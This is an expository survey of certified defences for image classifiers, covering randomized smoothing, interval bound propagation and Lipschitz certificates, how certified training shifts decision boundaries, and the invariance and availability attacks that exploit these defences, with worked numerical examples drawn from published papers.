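# Certified defences that move decision boundaries, and the attacks they make possible

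## Decision boundaries, certificates and the aim of ending the arms race

A certified defence is a way of building a classifier so that, for a given input, one can prove that no alteration below a stated size will change the prediction. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. Researchers developed certified defences in response to adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a classifier get them wrong, and to the failure of a run of earlier defences. To obtain the proof, the defender has to move the classifier's decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the prediction switches from one class to another. Attackers have since found ways to use both the moved boundary and the proof itself.

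### Boundaries, norms and perturbation balls

An image classifier takes a list of numbers, one for each pixel of a greyscale image, and computes a score for every class. It predicts the class with the highest score.

A simple example is an image of four grey pixels with the values 0.6, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A classifier adds the first and third values, subtracts the second and fourth, and answers "A" if the total is positive and "B" if it is negative. The total is 0.2, so the prediction is A. Darkening the first and third pixels by 0.06 and brightening the other two by 0.06 lowers the total by 0.24, to −0.04, and changes the prediction to B. If people still agree that the altered image is an A, it is an adversarial example. The label that human judges agree on is the oracle label, and a prediction is wrong if it differs from that label.

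The size of an alteration depends on the norm used to measure it. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel, here 0.06. The l2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares of the changes, here 0.12. All the inputs within a chosen distance ε of an image make up its perturbation ball, which is a box under l-infinity and a round ball under l2. A common l-infinity limit in experiments is 0.031, or about 8 of the 256 brightness levels of a digital image. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that an l2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

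The choice of norm and ε is part of the threat model, which specifies what an attacker may change and what the attacker knows. Most of this research assumes the white-box setting, in which the attacker knows the classifier's architecture and all its weights.

The four-pixel example also shows why tiny changes to each pixel can have a large effect. Under an l-infinity limit of ε, the attacker can shift the total by at most 4ε, since each pixel contributes at most ε. In an image with 784 pixels and weights of the same size, the attacker could shift the total by up to 784ε.

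### How the early defences fell

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on one family of certified networks, traces the field's origin to a security question. In 2013 Biggio and colleagues evaded support vector machines and neural networks with small malicious changes to the input, and Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example". Defences followed quickly, but most did not last long. One early defence trained the network on the output of the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the classifier's error. (The toy image above was altered with this attack.) Networks trained this way resisted the one-step attack but failed against stronger ones.

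The best-known refutation of unproven defences is *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018). It examined nine defences accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, all of which claimed white-box robustness without offering a proof. Seven owed their apparent strength to obfuscated gradients. Strong attacks follow the gradient, which shows how the error changes as each pixel changes, and these seven defences made the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples. Some put a preprocessing step without a usable derivative in front of the network. Others added randomness, or chained together so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded.

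Athalye and colleagues used fairly simple remedies. When a preprocessor was hard to differentiate, they ran it normally in the forward direction but computed the gradient as if it left the image unchanged. They handled randomness by averaging the gradient over many random draws. They circumvented six of the seven defences completely and one partially, each under the threat model its designers had chosen. Four of the seven, tested on their own, fell to 0% accuracy.

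Madry and colleagues' version of adversarial training is the one approach that survived. It trains the network on attacked inputs, generated afresh by projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small steps along the gradient and returns to the perturbation ball whenever it leaves. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, this defence kept 47% accuracy under attack at an l-infinity limit of 0.031. Brau and colleagues report that the best figure on that dataset has since risen to 74%, but this is still only a measurement against known attacks, and a better attack could lower it. Without a proof, a defender has to argue that no attack exists, and a single successful attack is enough to refute that.

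### The first trainable certificates

In *Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) asked, "Can we somehow end this arms race?" They argued that adversarial training should minimise the worst loss anywhere in the perturbation ball, but any particular attack gives only a lower bound on that loss. The loss looks low where the attack searches badly, so training can drift towards those places. They computed an upper bound instead, because computing the worst loss exactly could take hours for a single input, even on networks with a few hundred hidden units.

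An attack succeeds when it pushes the margin, the score of the wrong class minus the score of the right one, above zero. Between the original image and any point in the l-infinity ball, the margin can grow by at most ε times the steepest gradient anywhere in the ball, where steepness is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The bound has to cover the whole ball because a defence can easily flatten the gradient at the image itself and leave it steep a short distance away, which is how several of the broken defences had stopped one-step attacks. Finding the steepest gradient is intractable, so for networks with one hidden layer Raghunathan and colleagues replaced it with a somewhat larger number that can be computed by semidefinite programming, a type of convex optimisation. If the margin stays below zero even when calculated with this larger number, no attack within the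 ball can work, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

They tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of small grey images of handwritten digits. Their network had 500 hidden units and misclassified 4.2% of unaltered test images. The certificate showed that no attack with an l-infinity limit of 0.1 could push the error above 35%. The PGD attack raised the error to about 16%, so the true worst case lay between 16% and 35%.

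This network is tiny by present standards and the dataset is easy, so the figures are of historical interest, but a side result remains more relevant. An adversarially trained network of the same size did better against PGD, with 11% error, but the bound on its worst-case error was too loose to be useful. The bounds were also too loose on networks trained for a different certificate. Kolter and Wong's certificate, built from linear programs, guaranteed at most 26% error on a network trained for it but 99% on the network of Raghunathan and colleagues. The semidefinite bound gave 93% on Kolter and Wong's network. A usable certificate therefore required training the network for that certificate, and this certified training is what moves the decision boundary.

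### What a certificate covers

A certificate for an input is a proof that the prediction is constant throughout a perturbation ball around that input. The certified radius is the size of the largest ball for which the proof holds. The toy classifier's total is 0.2, and an l-infinity perturbation of size ε can shift it by at most 4ε, so the prediction stays at A for every perturbation smaller than 0.05.

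*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) distinguishes two properties of a certificate. A certificate is sound if the prediction is constant inside the radius. It is also complete if every larger ball contains an input with a different prediction, so that the radius reaches the decision boundary. The toy certificate is both sound and complete. For ordinary neural networks, complete methods require a great deal of computation (the underlying problem is NP-complete), and practical certifiers guarantee only soundness, so they may fail to certify an input that is robust.

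The definition does not involve the oracle label. Brau and colleagues state explicitly that if a model is confidently wrong at some input, a certificate guarantees only that the model stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier both labels correctly and certifies at a stated radius.

### Three ways to compute one

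**Bound propagation** tracks a range of inputs through the network. Its simplest form, interval bound propagation (IBP), replaces each pixel value x with the interval from x − ε to x + ε. IBP computes the lowest and highest value each unit in the first layer could take, then uses those intervals to do the same for the second layer, and so on to the scores. The prediction is certified if the lowest possible score of the predicted class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class.

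Interval bounds can be loose because they don't track which values move together. Suppose two units both copy the same pixel, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. This slack accumulates over many layers. Convex relaxations, which bound each unit with sloping lines instead of flat intervals, usually lose less. But Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *Et Tu Certifications* that both variants need too much time or memory for complex architectures or high-dimensional data.

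**Lipschitz bounds** use a limit on how fast the scores can change. A network has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by some distance moves the vector of scores by at most L times that distance. The top score's lead over the runner-up then gives a certified radius, which for the l2 norm is the lead divided by L√2. Once L is known, certifying an input takes a single run of the network.

Brau and colleagues give an example of why a large lead alone does not make a network robust. Around one CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary network had a lead of 10.2 but lost all of it within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have L = 1 had a far smaller lead but a certified radius of 0.24. A good L is hard to find. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a valid bound, but for an ordinary network it is usually far too large, so designers constrain every layer from the start. Attention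 layers, the core of transformer models, have no finite constant in their standard form, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

**Randomised smoothing** leaves the network alone and changes how one queries it. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times over, runs the original network on each noisy copy, and returns the class with the most votes. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning class and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote cannot change within the l2 radius

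r = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two terms are 1.28 and −1.28, their difference is 2.56, and r comes to about 0.64. An alteration of that size could change 100 pixels by some 16 brightness levels each.

The proof treats the noisy copies as a cloud around the image, with 90% of the cloud in region A. An attacker who shifts the image shifts the cloud with it. The worst shape region A could have for the defender is one with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. The boundary must then lie 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the centre of the cloud. After a shift of that length, the boundary runs through the centre and the vote is tied. Since some network could have a region of this shape, no larger ball can be proved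 from pA and pB alone.

In practice, one has to estimate the probabilities by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 0.1% chance that a given certificate is false. Certifying a single image from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, took 110 seconds, but the method works with a network of any size. It achieved certified accuracy on ImageNet of 49% at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3.0, when no other certified defence could handle that dataset.

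### Four meanings of "breaking" a certified defence

Researchers use the word "break" for quite different events.

A certificate is false if an input inside the certified ball changes the prediction. If the mathematics is correct, the fault is in the program. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined published code for a Lipschitz certifier. They trained an ordinary, non-robust MNIST network, then repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next. This hardly changes the network's true Lipschitz constants, but a bug made the program compute very small ones. The program reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and robust at an l2 radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues produced adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the images it had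 certified.

A certified radius can be wrong even when the code has no bugs, because the proofs assume exact real numbers and computers round. Jin and colleagues searched for adversarial inputs between the true radius and the computed one. When they also measured the alteration with ordinary floating-point software, they succeeded on up to 15% of the MNIST images they attacked for a neural network and on more than half the inputs for random linear classifiers. With a rigorous measurement, the rates were lower but above zero. Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius doesn't reliably fix this, because the rounding error depends on the model and the data.

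These faults can be repaired. Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier whose code carries a machine-checked proof, and Jin and colleagues propose arithmetic that tracks its own rounding. *Certified Federated Adversarial Training* (2021) points out that a sound certificate cannot, by definition, be contradicted, so an attacker has to look for another way to attack. Most attacks that exploit certified defences do this and leave the proof intact.

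A certificate can be sound even though the label is wrong. Inside the certified ball, a small change can alter the oracle label while the prediction stays the same (an invariance attack). An attacker can also move an image far outside its original ball, deep into the region of a wrong class, where it receives a large certificate of its own (certificate spoofing). The certificate doesn't protect against either attack because, as Cullen and colleagues stress, it doesn't show whether an input is clean or adversarial.

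The attack works just outside the certified ball. A certificate with a radius of 0.64 doesn't cover an alteration of 0.65, and people are unlikely to see a difference between the two. Such an attack violates the threat model, so it doesn't disprove the certificate, but it still matters if users have taken "certified" to mean "safe". The published radius also helps the attacker, who can skip every smaller alteration when searching.

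A smoothed classifier abstains when the vote is too close to call. Cohen and colleagues themselves observed that an alteration slightly smaller than the certified radius can bring the vote almost to a tie, and so force abstention at a high rate. The theorem still holds, since the true majority class has not changed, but the user gets no prediction. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) treats this as an attack in its own right, because an adversary who can trigger abstention at will can keep the system permanently on whatever fallback its designers have provided.

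## How certified training moves the decision boundary

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights to lower its average loss, which is small when the correct class scores far above the others and grows as the gap narrows. Certified training instead lowers an upper bound on the loss anywhere in the perturbation ball around each training image. Weights that make this bound small keep the decision boundary out of the ball. Randomised smoothing also moves the boundary, but it does so at prediction time, through the vote over noisy copies.

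### One training step

De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, give the objective in its usual form. For an image x with correct label y, one would like to minimise the worst-case loss

L*(x, y) = max L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε,

where f(x′) is the list of scores at x′. Since the exact maximum takes too long to compute, adversarial training substitutes a lower bound, the loss at whatever point an attack finds, and certified training substitutes an upper bound.

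A network with one input pixel, x, is enough to show the steps. It has two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, which both copy x, and it computes the margin m = 2h₁ − h₂ − 0.5. It predicts class A if m is positive and class B if m is negative. Since both units equal x, the margin is x − 0.5 and the boundary is at x = 0.5. The training set contains a class A example at x = 0.7 and a class B example at x = 0.3, and ε is 0.1.

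For the A, interval bound propagation (IBP) starts with the interval from 0.6 to 0.8, stored as a centre of 0.7 and a radius of 0.1. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the rule for a layer with weights W and biases b. The new centre is W times the old centre plus b, and the new radius is |W| times the old radius, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Most networks then apply a ReLU, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero, and IBP applies it to both ends of each interval. Here each hidden unit gets the interval from 0.6 to 0.8. The margin has centre 1.4 − 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 and radius (2 + 1) × 0.1 = 0.3, so IBP places it between −0.1 and 0.5.

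The procedure then computes the loss at the bottom of that range. The standard loss for two classes is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin. At the unaltered A, m is 0.2 and the loss is 0.60. A perfect attack would find the worst point in the interval, x = 0.6, where the margin is 0.1 and the loss is 0.64. The certified loss is 0.74, because it uses the bottom of the range, −0.1, as the margin. With more than two classes, the procedure bounds the correct class's lead over each rival separately and computes the loss as if all the smallest leads occurred together, even if no single input produces them all.

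The last step is to update the weights. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) points out that the bounds are differentiable functions of the weights, so ordinary gradient descent can optimise them directly. For example, lowering the constant 0.5 raises the bound of −0.1 by moving the boundary away from the A, and reducing the weight on h₂ raises it by narrowing the interval. Training repeats this update for each batch of images, over many passes through the training set.

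Once the lower bound on the margin is above zero, the whole interval around the A lies on the A side, so the boundary is more than ε away. The same argument holds for any number of pixels and for any training image whose bound has become positive. It doesn't hold for training images whose bound is not positive, and it doesn't automatically extend to new images. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2018) claims provable robustness on the training data. For unseen images, it claims only that its check will flag every adversarial example, along with some harmless images.

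### Slack pushes the boundary further than ε

In the toy network the boundary is 0.2 away from both training points, which is twice ε, so both points are robust. IBP certifies neither. With these weights its bound has a radius of 0.3, so it certifies a point only if the boundary is more than 0.3 away, three times the distance that robustness requires. The two points are only 0.4 apart, so IBP could not certify both wherever the boundary was placed.

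Training can avoid this problem by changing the other weights. If the weight on h₂ goes to zero and the constant to 1, the margin becomes 2h₁ − 1. The boundary is still at 0.5, but IBP now puts the margin of the A between 0.2 and 0.6 and that of the B between −0.6 and −0.2, so it certifies both. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, showed that large networks can adapt in a similar way. The IBP bound is often weak on an ordinarily trained network, but with a suitable loss and schedule the network changes until the bound is tight. The schedule matters because wide intervals at the start would dominate training. A typical CIFAR-10 recipe trains for 100 passes without any perturbation, then raises ε gradually over the next 800.

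A real network usually can't remove all the slack in this way, because it needs units that work against each other to produce a curved boundary. In relaxations that bound units more tightly than IBP, the main source of slack is the unstable neuron, a ReLU unit whose input may be negative for some points in the perturbation ball and positive for others. The certifier has to cover both cases, so it considers a larger set of outputs than real inputs can produce. When this larger set crosses the correct boundary, the loss penalises the network for having that boundary, even though no input in the ball crosses it.

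De Palma and colleagues report that IBP, although it is the loosest of the common relaxations, usually trains better networks than tighter ones because its loss is easier to optimise. IBP is still central to recent certified training, but *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) notes that newer schemes combine it with adversarial attacks.

### The accuracy lost to convex relaxations

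De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, measured the resulting loss of accuracy. They trained networks of the same architecture with adversarial training and with four certified methods: IBP, a faster variant called Fast-IBP, CROWN-IBP, which combines IBP with a tighter relaxation, and COAP, Wong and Kolter's method. They attacked every network with AutoAttack, a suite of strong attacks. For both kinds of network, the robust error in their comparison is therefore the error measured under these attacks, not a bound from the certificates. The true worst-case error may be higher, especially for the adversarially trained networks.

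The table shows some of their results. Each cell gives the error on unaltered images, then the error under attack. The right-hand column shows the certified method that did best under attack.

| Dataset and limit | Adversarial training | Best certified method |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l-infinity 0.3 | 0.8% / 9.5% | 1.5% / 5.8% (Fast-IBP) |
| MNIST, l2 0.75 | 0.6% / 3.5% | 3.0% / 10.0% (COAP) |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 4/255 | 19% / 51% | 45% / 59% (Fast-IBP) |
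| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 24% / 70% | 54% / 67% (CROWN-IBP) |
| CIFAR-10, l2 72/255 | 17% / 39% | 57% / 63% (COAP) |

On CIFAR-10, certified training usually produces a network that is less accurate on both clean images and real attacks. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, the gaps reached 35 percentage points on clean images and 20 points under attack. At the largest l2 limit on CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP and Fast-IBP both had 90% error with and without an attack, the same error as giving every image one label when ten classes are equally common. A network that does this is perfectly robust because it has no decision boundary near any image, but it is useless as a classifier.

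Certified training doesn't always reduce robust accuracy; the effect depends on the task and the network. The clear exception is MNIST under l-infinity perturbations, where Fast-IBP had the lowest error under attack at every limit tested, with 10.4% against 32.1% at a limit of 0.4. At the largest l-infinity limit on CIFAR-10, two certified methods were also slightly ahead under attack, but they misclassified more than half the clean images. De Palma and colleagues also found that pure IBP beat adversarial training with a ten-step PGD attack at large perturbation sizes on CIFAR-10, using shallower networks trained for longer.

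De Bartolomeis and colleagues compared COAP, a certified training method, with adversarial training on synthetic data in ten dimensions, with one class on a sphere and the other on a larger sphere around it. In one experiment, the spheres were 20 units apart and the attacker could move a point by at most 5. A boundary halfway between the spheres would have been 10 units from every point, twice the distance needed. Yet COAP's accuracy was up to 25 percentage points lower than adversarial training's on unaltered data and up to 45 percentage points lower under attack. The perturbation balls of the two classes were far apart, so the overlap that caused the lower accuracy can't have been between them.

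The gap widened when they raised the perturbation limit, moved the spheres closer together, or allowed perturbations in directions closer to the shortest route across the boundary. In each case the number of unstable neurons also rose, which fits the explanation that loose bounds push the boundary too far. The evidence is correlational, though, and they note that nobody can change the number of unstable neurons while holding everything else in the network fixed.

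### Smoothing moves the boundary at prediction time

Randomised smoothing needs no bound on the network's internal values, but its vote over noisy copies of an input can still move the decision boundary. If the input lies on a flat edge of a class's region, half the copies fall on each side, so the vote is tied and the edge stays where it was. If the region bulges outwards there, fewer than half the copies fall inside, so the region loses that point and its edge moves inwards.

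In one dimension the arithmetic is short. Suppose that one class occupies the interval from −1 to 1 and a second class everything else. At a point x, the share of noisy copies that land in the interval is

Φ((1 − x)/σ) − Φ((−1 − x)/σ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The smoothed edge is the point at which this share falls to one half.

| σ | Share of the vote at x = 0 | Smoothed edge | Certified radius at x = 0 |
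|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 1.0 | 68% | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| 1.4 | 52% | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| 1.5 | 49.5% | none | none |

Above σ = 1.48, noise moves even the centre of the interval outside it more than half the time, so the smoothed classifier never predicts the class. The certified radii in the last column, which come from Cohen and colleagues' formula, are smaller than the actual distance to the smoothed edge. The formula assumes the worst case, a flat boundary, where the class's probability falls faster as the input moves towards the edge than it does for an interval.

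Points that smoothing assigns to the wrong class can still have certified labels. At σ = 1.4, the point 0.9 is inside the original interval, but 56% of its noisy copies fall outside. The smoothed classifier therefore gives the unperturbed point the wrong label, with a certified radius of about 0.21.

Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this happens in general. Let R be the radius of the smallest ball that contains a class's whole region, d the number of input dimensions and c the number of classes. They say that a region shrinks if the smallest ball that contains it gets smaller. Their theorem states that any bounded region shrinks once

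σ > R√c / √(2(d − 1)).

According to a second theorem, a ball-shaped region has vanished once σ exceeds R√c/√d. A point counts as still belonging to the class if it gets at least 1/c of the vote. This criterion is generous, so real regions may vanish at a smaller σ.

The √d comes from the length of the noise. In high dimensions, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions nearly always has a length close to σ√d. A noisy copy of the centre of a ball therefore almost always lands outside the ball unless the radius exceeds roughly σ√d. For a ball of radius 1 and two classes, Mohapatra and colleagues calculated that the region vanishes at σ = 0.651 in three dimensions and at 0.141 in fifty. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so at σ = 0.25 a ball-shaped region would need a radius of about 14 to avoid vanishing. Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 all fit into a ball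 of radius 28. From this, Mohapatra and colleagues conclude that a class whose region lies within the volume spanned by the training images has no certifiable points once σ reaches about 0.71, whatever the dimension. Cohen and colleagues used values of σ up to 1.0.

The strictest version of this result does not apply to real networks, because a class's region may extend far outside the range of valid pixel values. Mohapatra and colleagues therefore also studied regions that fit inside a cone. These never vanish, but the tip retreats by a distance proportional to σ if the cone is narrow enough. This condition is weak. For CIFAR-10, the angle between the axis and the side of the cone only has to be below 83.2°, where 90° would make the boundary flat. With two classes, any angle below 90° is enough.

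### Uneven losses across classes, and why training with noise doesn't cure them

Nobody knows the shapes of the decision regions in a large image network, so the evidence that what the theorems show to be possible does happen comes from the accuracy of individual classes. Mohapatra and colleagues first smoothed a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise. Before smoothing, its accuracy ranged from 78% on the worst class to 96% on the best. At σ = 0.12, the best class had 100% accuracy and the median class had 15%. At σ = 0.5, one class had 98% and more than three quarters of the classes had 0%. Part of this collapse occurs because the network can't recognise noisy images, but the result also matches the geometric prediction that a single class takes over most of the space those images occupy.

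Practitioners therefore train the network on noisy images, using the same σ as for smoothing. This helps because a compact class has many points near its edge, and spreading those points out with noise enlarges the class's region before the vote shrinks it again. With this training, the accuracies at σ = 0.12 range from 67% to 94%.

The two effects don't cancel, and the mismatch grows with σ. At σ = 0.12, Mohapatra and colleagues report 67% accuracy on cats and 92% on automobiles, the best class they name. At σ = 1.00, accuracy is 22% on cats and 68% on ships. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) repeat these four percentages in a paper on input-dependent smoothing, although their text mistakenly names "cat" as both the worst and the best class at σ = 0.12. In their own experiments, the standard deviation of accuracy across the ten classes rose from 7.6 points at σ = 0.12 to 12.2 at σ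 = 0.50. Letting σ vary from image to image left that spread almost unchanged.

Mohapatra and colleagues trace the problem to a difference between two objectives. Training with noise lowers the average loss over individual noisy copies, but the smoothed classifier is correct whenever the majority of copies are labelled correctly. A network that labels 60% of the copies of every image correctly would make no mistakes after an exact vote, but its training loss would still be high. Further training to correct the remaining copies can enlarge some decision regions and shrink others. On an artificial dataset scaled to the range from 0 to 1, they show that smoothing a classifier trained with noise can open a gap of nearly 100 points between two classes, starting at σ of about 0.7.

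The usual training may approximate the noise too crudely, since it draws one noisy copy of an image at a time. Drawing 10 or 25 copies raised accuracy on the worst class from 46% to about 52% at σ = 0.50, but with 50 copies it fell to 0%. Drawing more copies is evidently not a reliable remedy.

A defender who looks only at the certificates could miss the shift in the decision boundary. On correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, the average certified radius rose steadily from 0.34 at σ = 0.12 to 1.80 at σ = 3.00. When Mohapatra and colleagues counted misclassified images as having radius zero, the average peaked at 0.51 at σ = 0.50, then fell to 0.32. Accuracy on the worst class was about 1% at σ = 3.00.

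Abstentions account for most of the lost accuracy. Súkeník and colleagues broke down the results of Cohen and colleagues' procedure and found that as σ rose from 0.12 to 1.00, accuracy fell from 81% to 47%, abstentions rose from 4% to 29%, and wrong answers rose from 15% to 24%. With a larger σ, noisy copies of an input fall into more classes, so the leading class more often lacks a clear majority, even where the boundary has hardly moved.

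### How far ordinary adversarial training moves the boundary

Adversarial training also moves the boundary. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how far on MNIST in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. For each test image, they found a direction in which an attack on an undefended network succeeds. Moving along that direction in steps of 0.05, they reached the network's boundary at an average l2 distance of 1.64. They then measured the distance along the same line from this crossing to a second network's boundary. This distance averaged 0.32 when the second network was also undefended and 0.63 when it was adversarially trained.

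Tramèr and colleagues considered this displacement too small to matter. An attack of length 5, which they used throughout, easily overshoots both boundaries, since 1.64 and 0.63 add up to only 2.27. They thought the defence had mostly damaged the gradients that attackers follow and left the boundary roughly where it was. Their measurement has two limitations. The gap is an absolute difference, so it doesn't show whether the boundary moved towards the images or away from them. The experiment also used an early form of adversarial training, which was much weaker than the PGD version of Madry and colleagues.

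A certificate rules out such a small displacement. An l-infinity ball of radius 0.1 around a 784-pixel image includes every change that shifts all the pixels by 0.1, and such a change has an l2 length of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. The boundary of a network certified at that radius must therefore be at least 2.8 away in those directions. At the l-infinity limit of 0.3 that De Bartolomeis and colleagues tested on MNIST, the minimum distance is 8.4. Tramèr and colleagues measured different directions, so the numbers don't give an exact ratio, but 8.4 is well beyond the reach of their attack of length 5.

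## Changing the true label inside the certified region

Certified training pushes a network's decision boundary at least ε away from the images it certifies, but it does not change where people draw the boundary between classes. If the human boundary is closer than ε to an image, the certified region around that image contains inputs that people would put in another class, and the network must misclassify them. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) used such inputs to attack a certified network in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*.

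### Sensitivity, invariance and misaligned distances

Tramèr and colleagues write f for the classifier and O for the oracle, which returns the class people would see in an input, or "garbage" if they would see none. An altered image x* within distance ε of a correctly classified image x is a sensitivity example if f(x*) ≠ f(x). It is an invariance example if f(x*) = f(x) while O(x*) ≠ O(x) and O(x*) is not garbage, meaning that people see a different class but the prediction stays the same. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, and overly invariant models still classify it as a 3.

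The definition of a sensitivity example does not refer to the oracle. It assumes that no change smaller than ε affects the true label, so any change in the prediction must be a mistake. Certified accuracy depends on the same assumption, and an invariance attack works where it is false.

Whether it is false for a given image depends on ε*(x), the size of the smallest change that moves x into another true class. Choosing ε would be easy with a distance under which every input of the same class as x lay closer to x than any input of a different class. Tramèr and colleagues call such a distance aligned with the oracle, and any other distance misaligned. (They also prove that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself.)

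The l-infinity norm is badly misaligned for handwriting. Shifting a 3 sideways by one pixel turns some pixels along the edges of its strokes from black to nearly white. The l-infinity distance is then close to 1, the largest possible, and the image is still a 3. Much smaller changes, of 0.4 or less, can turn a digit into a different one. With a misaligned norm the defender has two options, and both fail somewhere:

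- **ε at or below ε*(x).** The certified ball contains no input of another class. But some inputs outside the ball, such as the shifted 3, still belong to the class of x, and the classifier may get them wrong. It remains too sensitive.
- **ε above ε*(x).** The ball contains an input x₂ of another class. A classifier that is right at x and constant throughout the ball must be wrong at x₂. It has become too invariant.

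When ε is above ε*(x), the certificate helps the attacker. An attacker who has found x₂ can't be sure that an ordinary network will misclassify it, but a certificate at x guarantees the error, because the network must give x₂ the same label as x.

### Where the idea came from

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) introduced invariance-based adversarial examples in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They studied undefended networks and put no limit on the size of the change to an image. For the attack, they built an invertible network, one whose input can be recomputed exactly from its output. Its error on ImageNet was 29.5%, close to that of standard networks such as VGG19 (28.7%). Its output consisted of the 1,000 class scores and a remainder that the classifier ignored. They combined the scores of one image with the remainder of another and ran the network backwards.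 The result looked like the second image but had exactly the class probabilities of the first. A gradient-based version of the attack did the same to a ResNet-152, a standard network that isn't invertible.

Even without robustness training, networks can therefore ignore much of what people see. Jacobsen and colleagues partly attribute this to the usual training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using the rest.

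Tramèr and colleagues added the limit ε because the attack is trivial without one. Any unaltered digit that the network mistakes for an 8 is an unbounded invariance example for an 8.

The first bounded version of the attack appeared in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by the same five researchers. In its toy problem, the two kinds of attack expose different faults in one classifier. The classifier has to distinguish two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, by measuring a point's distance from the centre. It ignores ten of the dimensions but still gets nearly 100% of test points right.

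An attacker can take a point on the outer sphere, shrink its 490 visible coordinates and enlarge the ten hidden ones to compensate. The point stays on the outer sphere but the prediction flips, so this is a sensitivity attack. Starting from the inner sphere, the attacker can enlarge the hidden coordinates alone until the point reaches the outer sphere. Its true class changes but the prediction doesn't, so this is an invariance attack. Neither attack works from the other sphere, so a tester who used only sensitivity attacks would conclude that the classifier was perfectly robust on the inner sphere.

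### What a limit of 0.4 permits

Most pixels in an MNIST digit are close to 0 (black background) or 1 (white stroke). Under an l-infinity limit of 0.4, the attacker can change all 784 pixels at once, raising background pixels to 0.4 and lowering stroke pixels to 0.6.

At a limit of ε = 0.4, an attacker can hide part of a stroke by lowering it to 0.6 and raising its surroundings to 0.4, which leaves a contrast of 0.2. A new stroke drawn at 0.4 on a black background has a contrast of 0.4, twice that of the hidden stroke. At a limit of 0.3, the hidden stroke has the higher contrast, 0.4 compared with 0.3 for the new one. The two are equal at ε = 1/3. This may help explain why attacks by hand were so much more successful at 0.4 than at 0.3, although how people read a digit depends on more than contrast.

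Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) considered a simple robust classifier that shows why a network might overlook such strokes. It first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1. Rounding removes most changes smaller than about 0.5, so the classifier is highly robust under the l-infinity norm. It also erases a new stroke at 0.4 and restores a faded one at 0.6 to full strength. They show two images that people read as different digits, such as a 1 and a 4, but that become identical after rounding.

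### Building the examples

The automated attack starts from an image, say an 8, and searches for the nearest image of a different digit. It makes altered copies of training images of the other digits, rotated by up to 20 degrees, shifted by up to 6 pixels, sheared by up to 20% or resized by up to 50%. These alterations normally don't change a digit's label. It then picks the copy closest to the 8, perhaps a 3 with the same slant and position.

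The remaining steps depend on the norm. Under the l0 norm, which counts the pixels that change, the program marks every pixel that differs between the 8 and the 3 by more than half the grey scale. Many of these differences don't matter for telling an 8 from a 3, so the program groups the marked pixels into regions and tries every combination of regions. A generative model, trained to estimate how plausible an image is as a given digit, scores the results. This selection halved the number of changed pixels on average. The successful examples differ from their originals in about 26 pixels, or 3% of the image.

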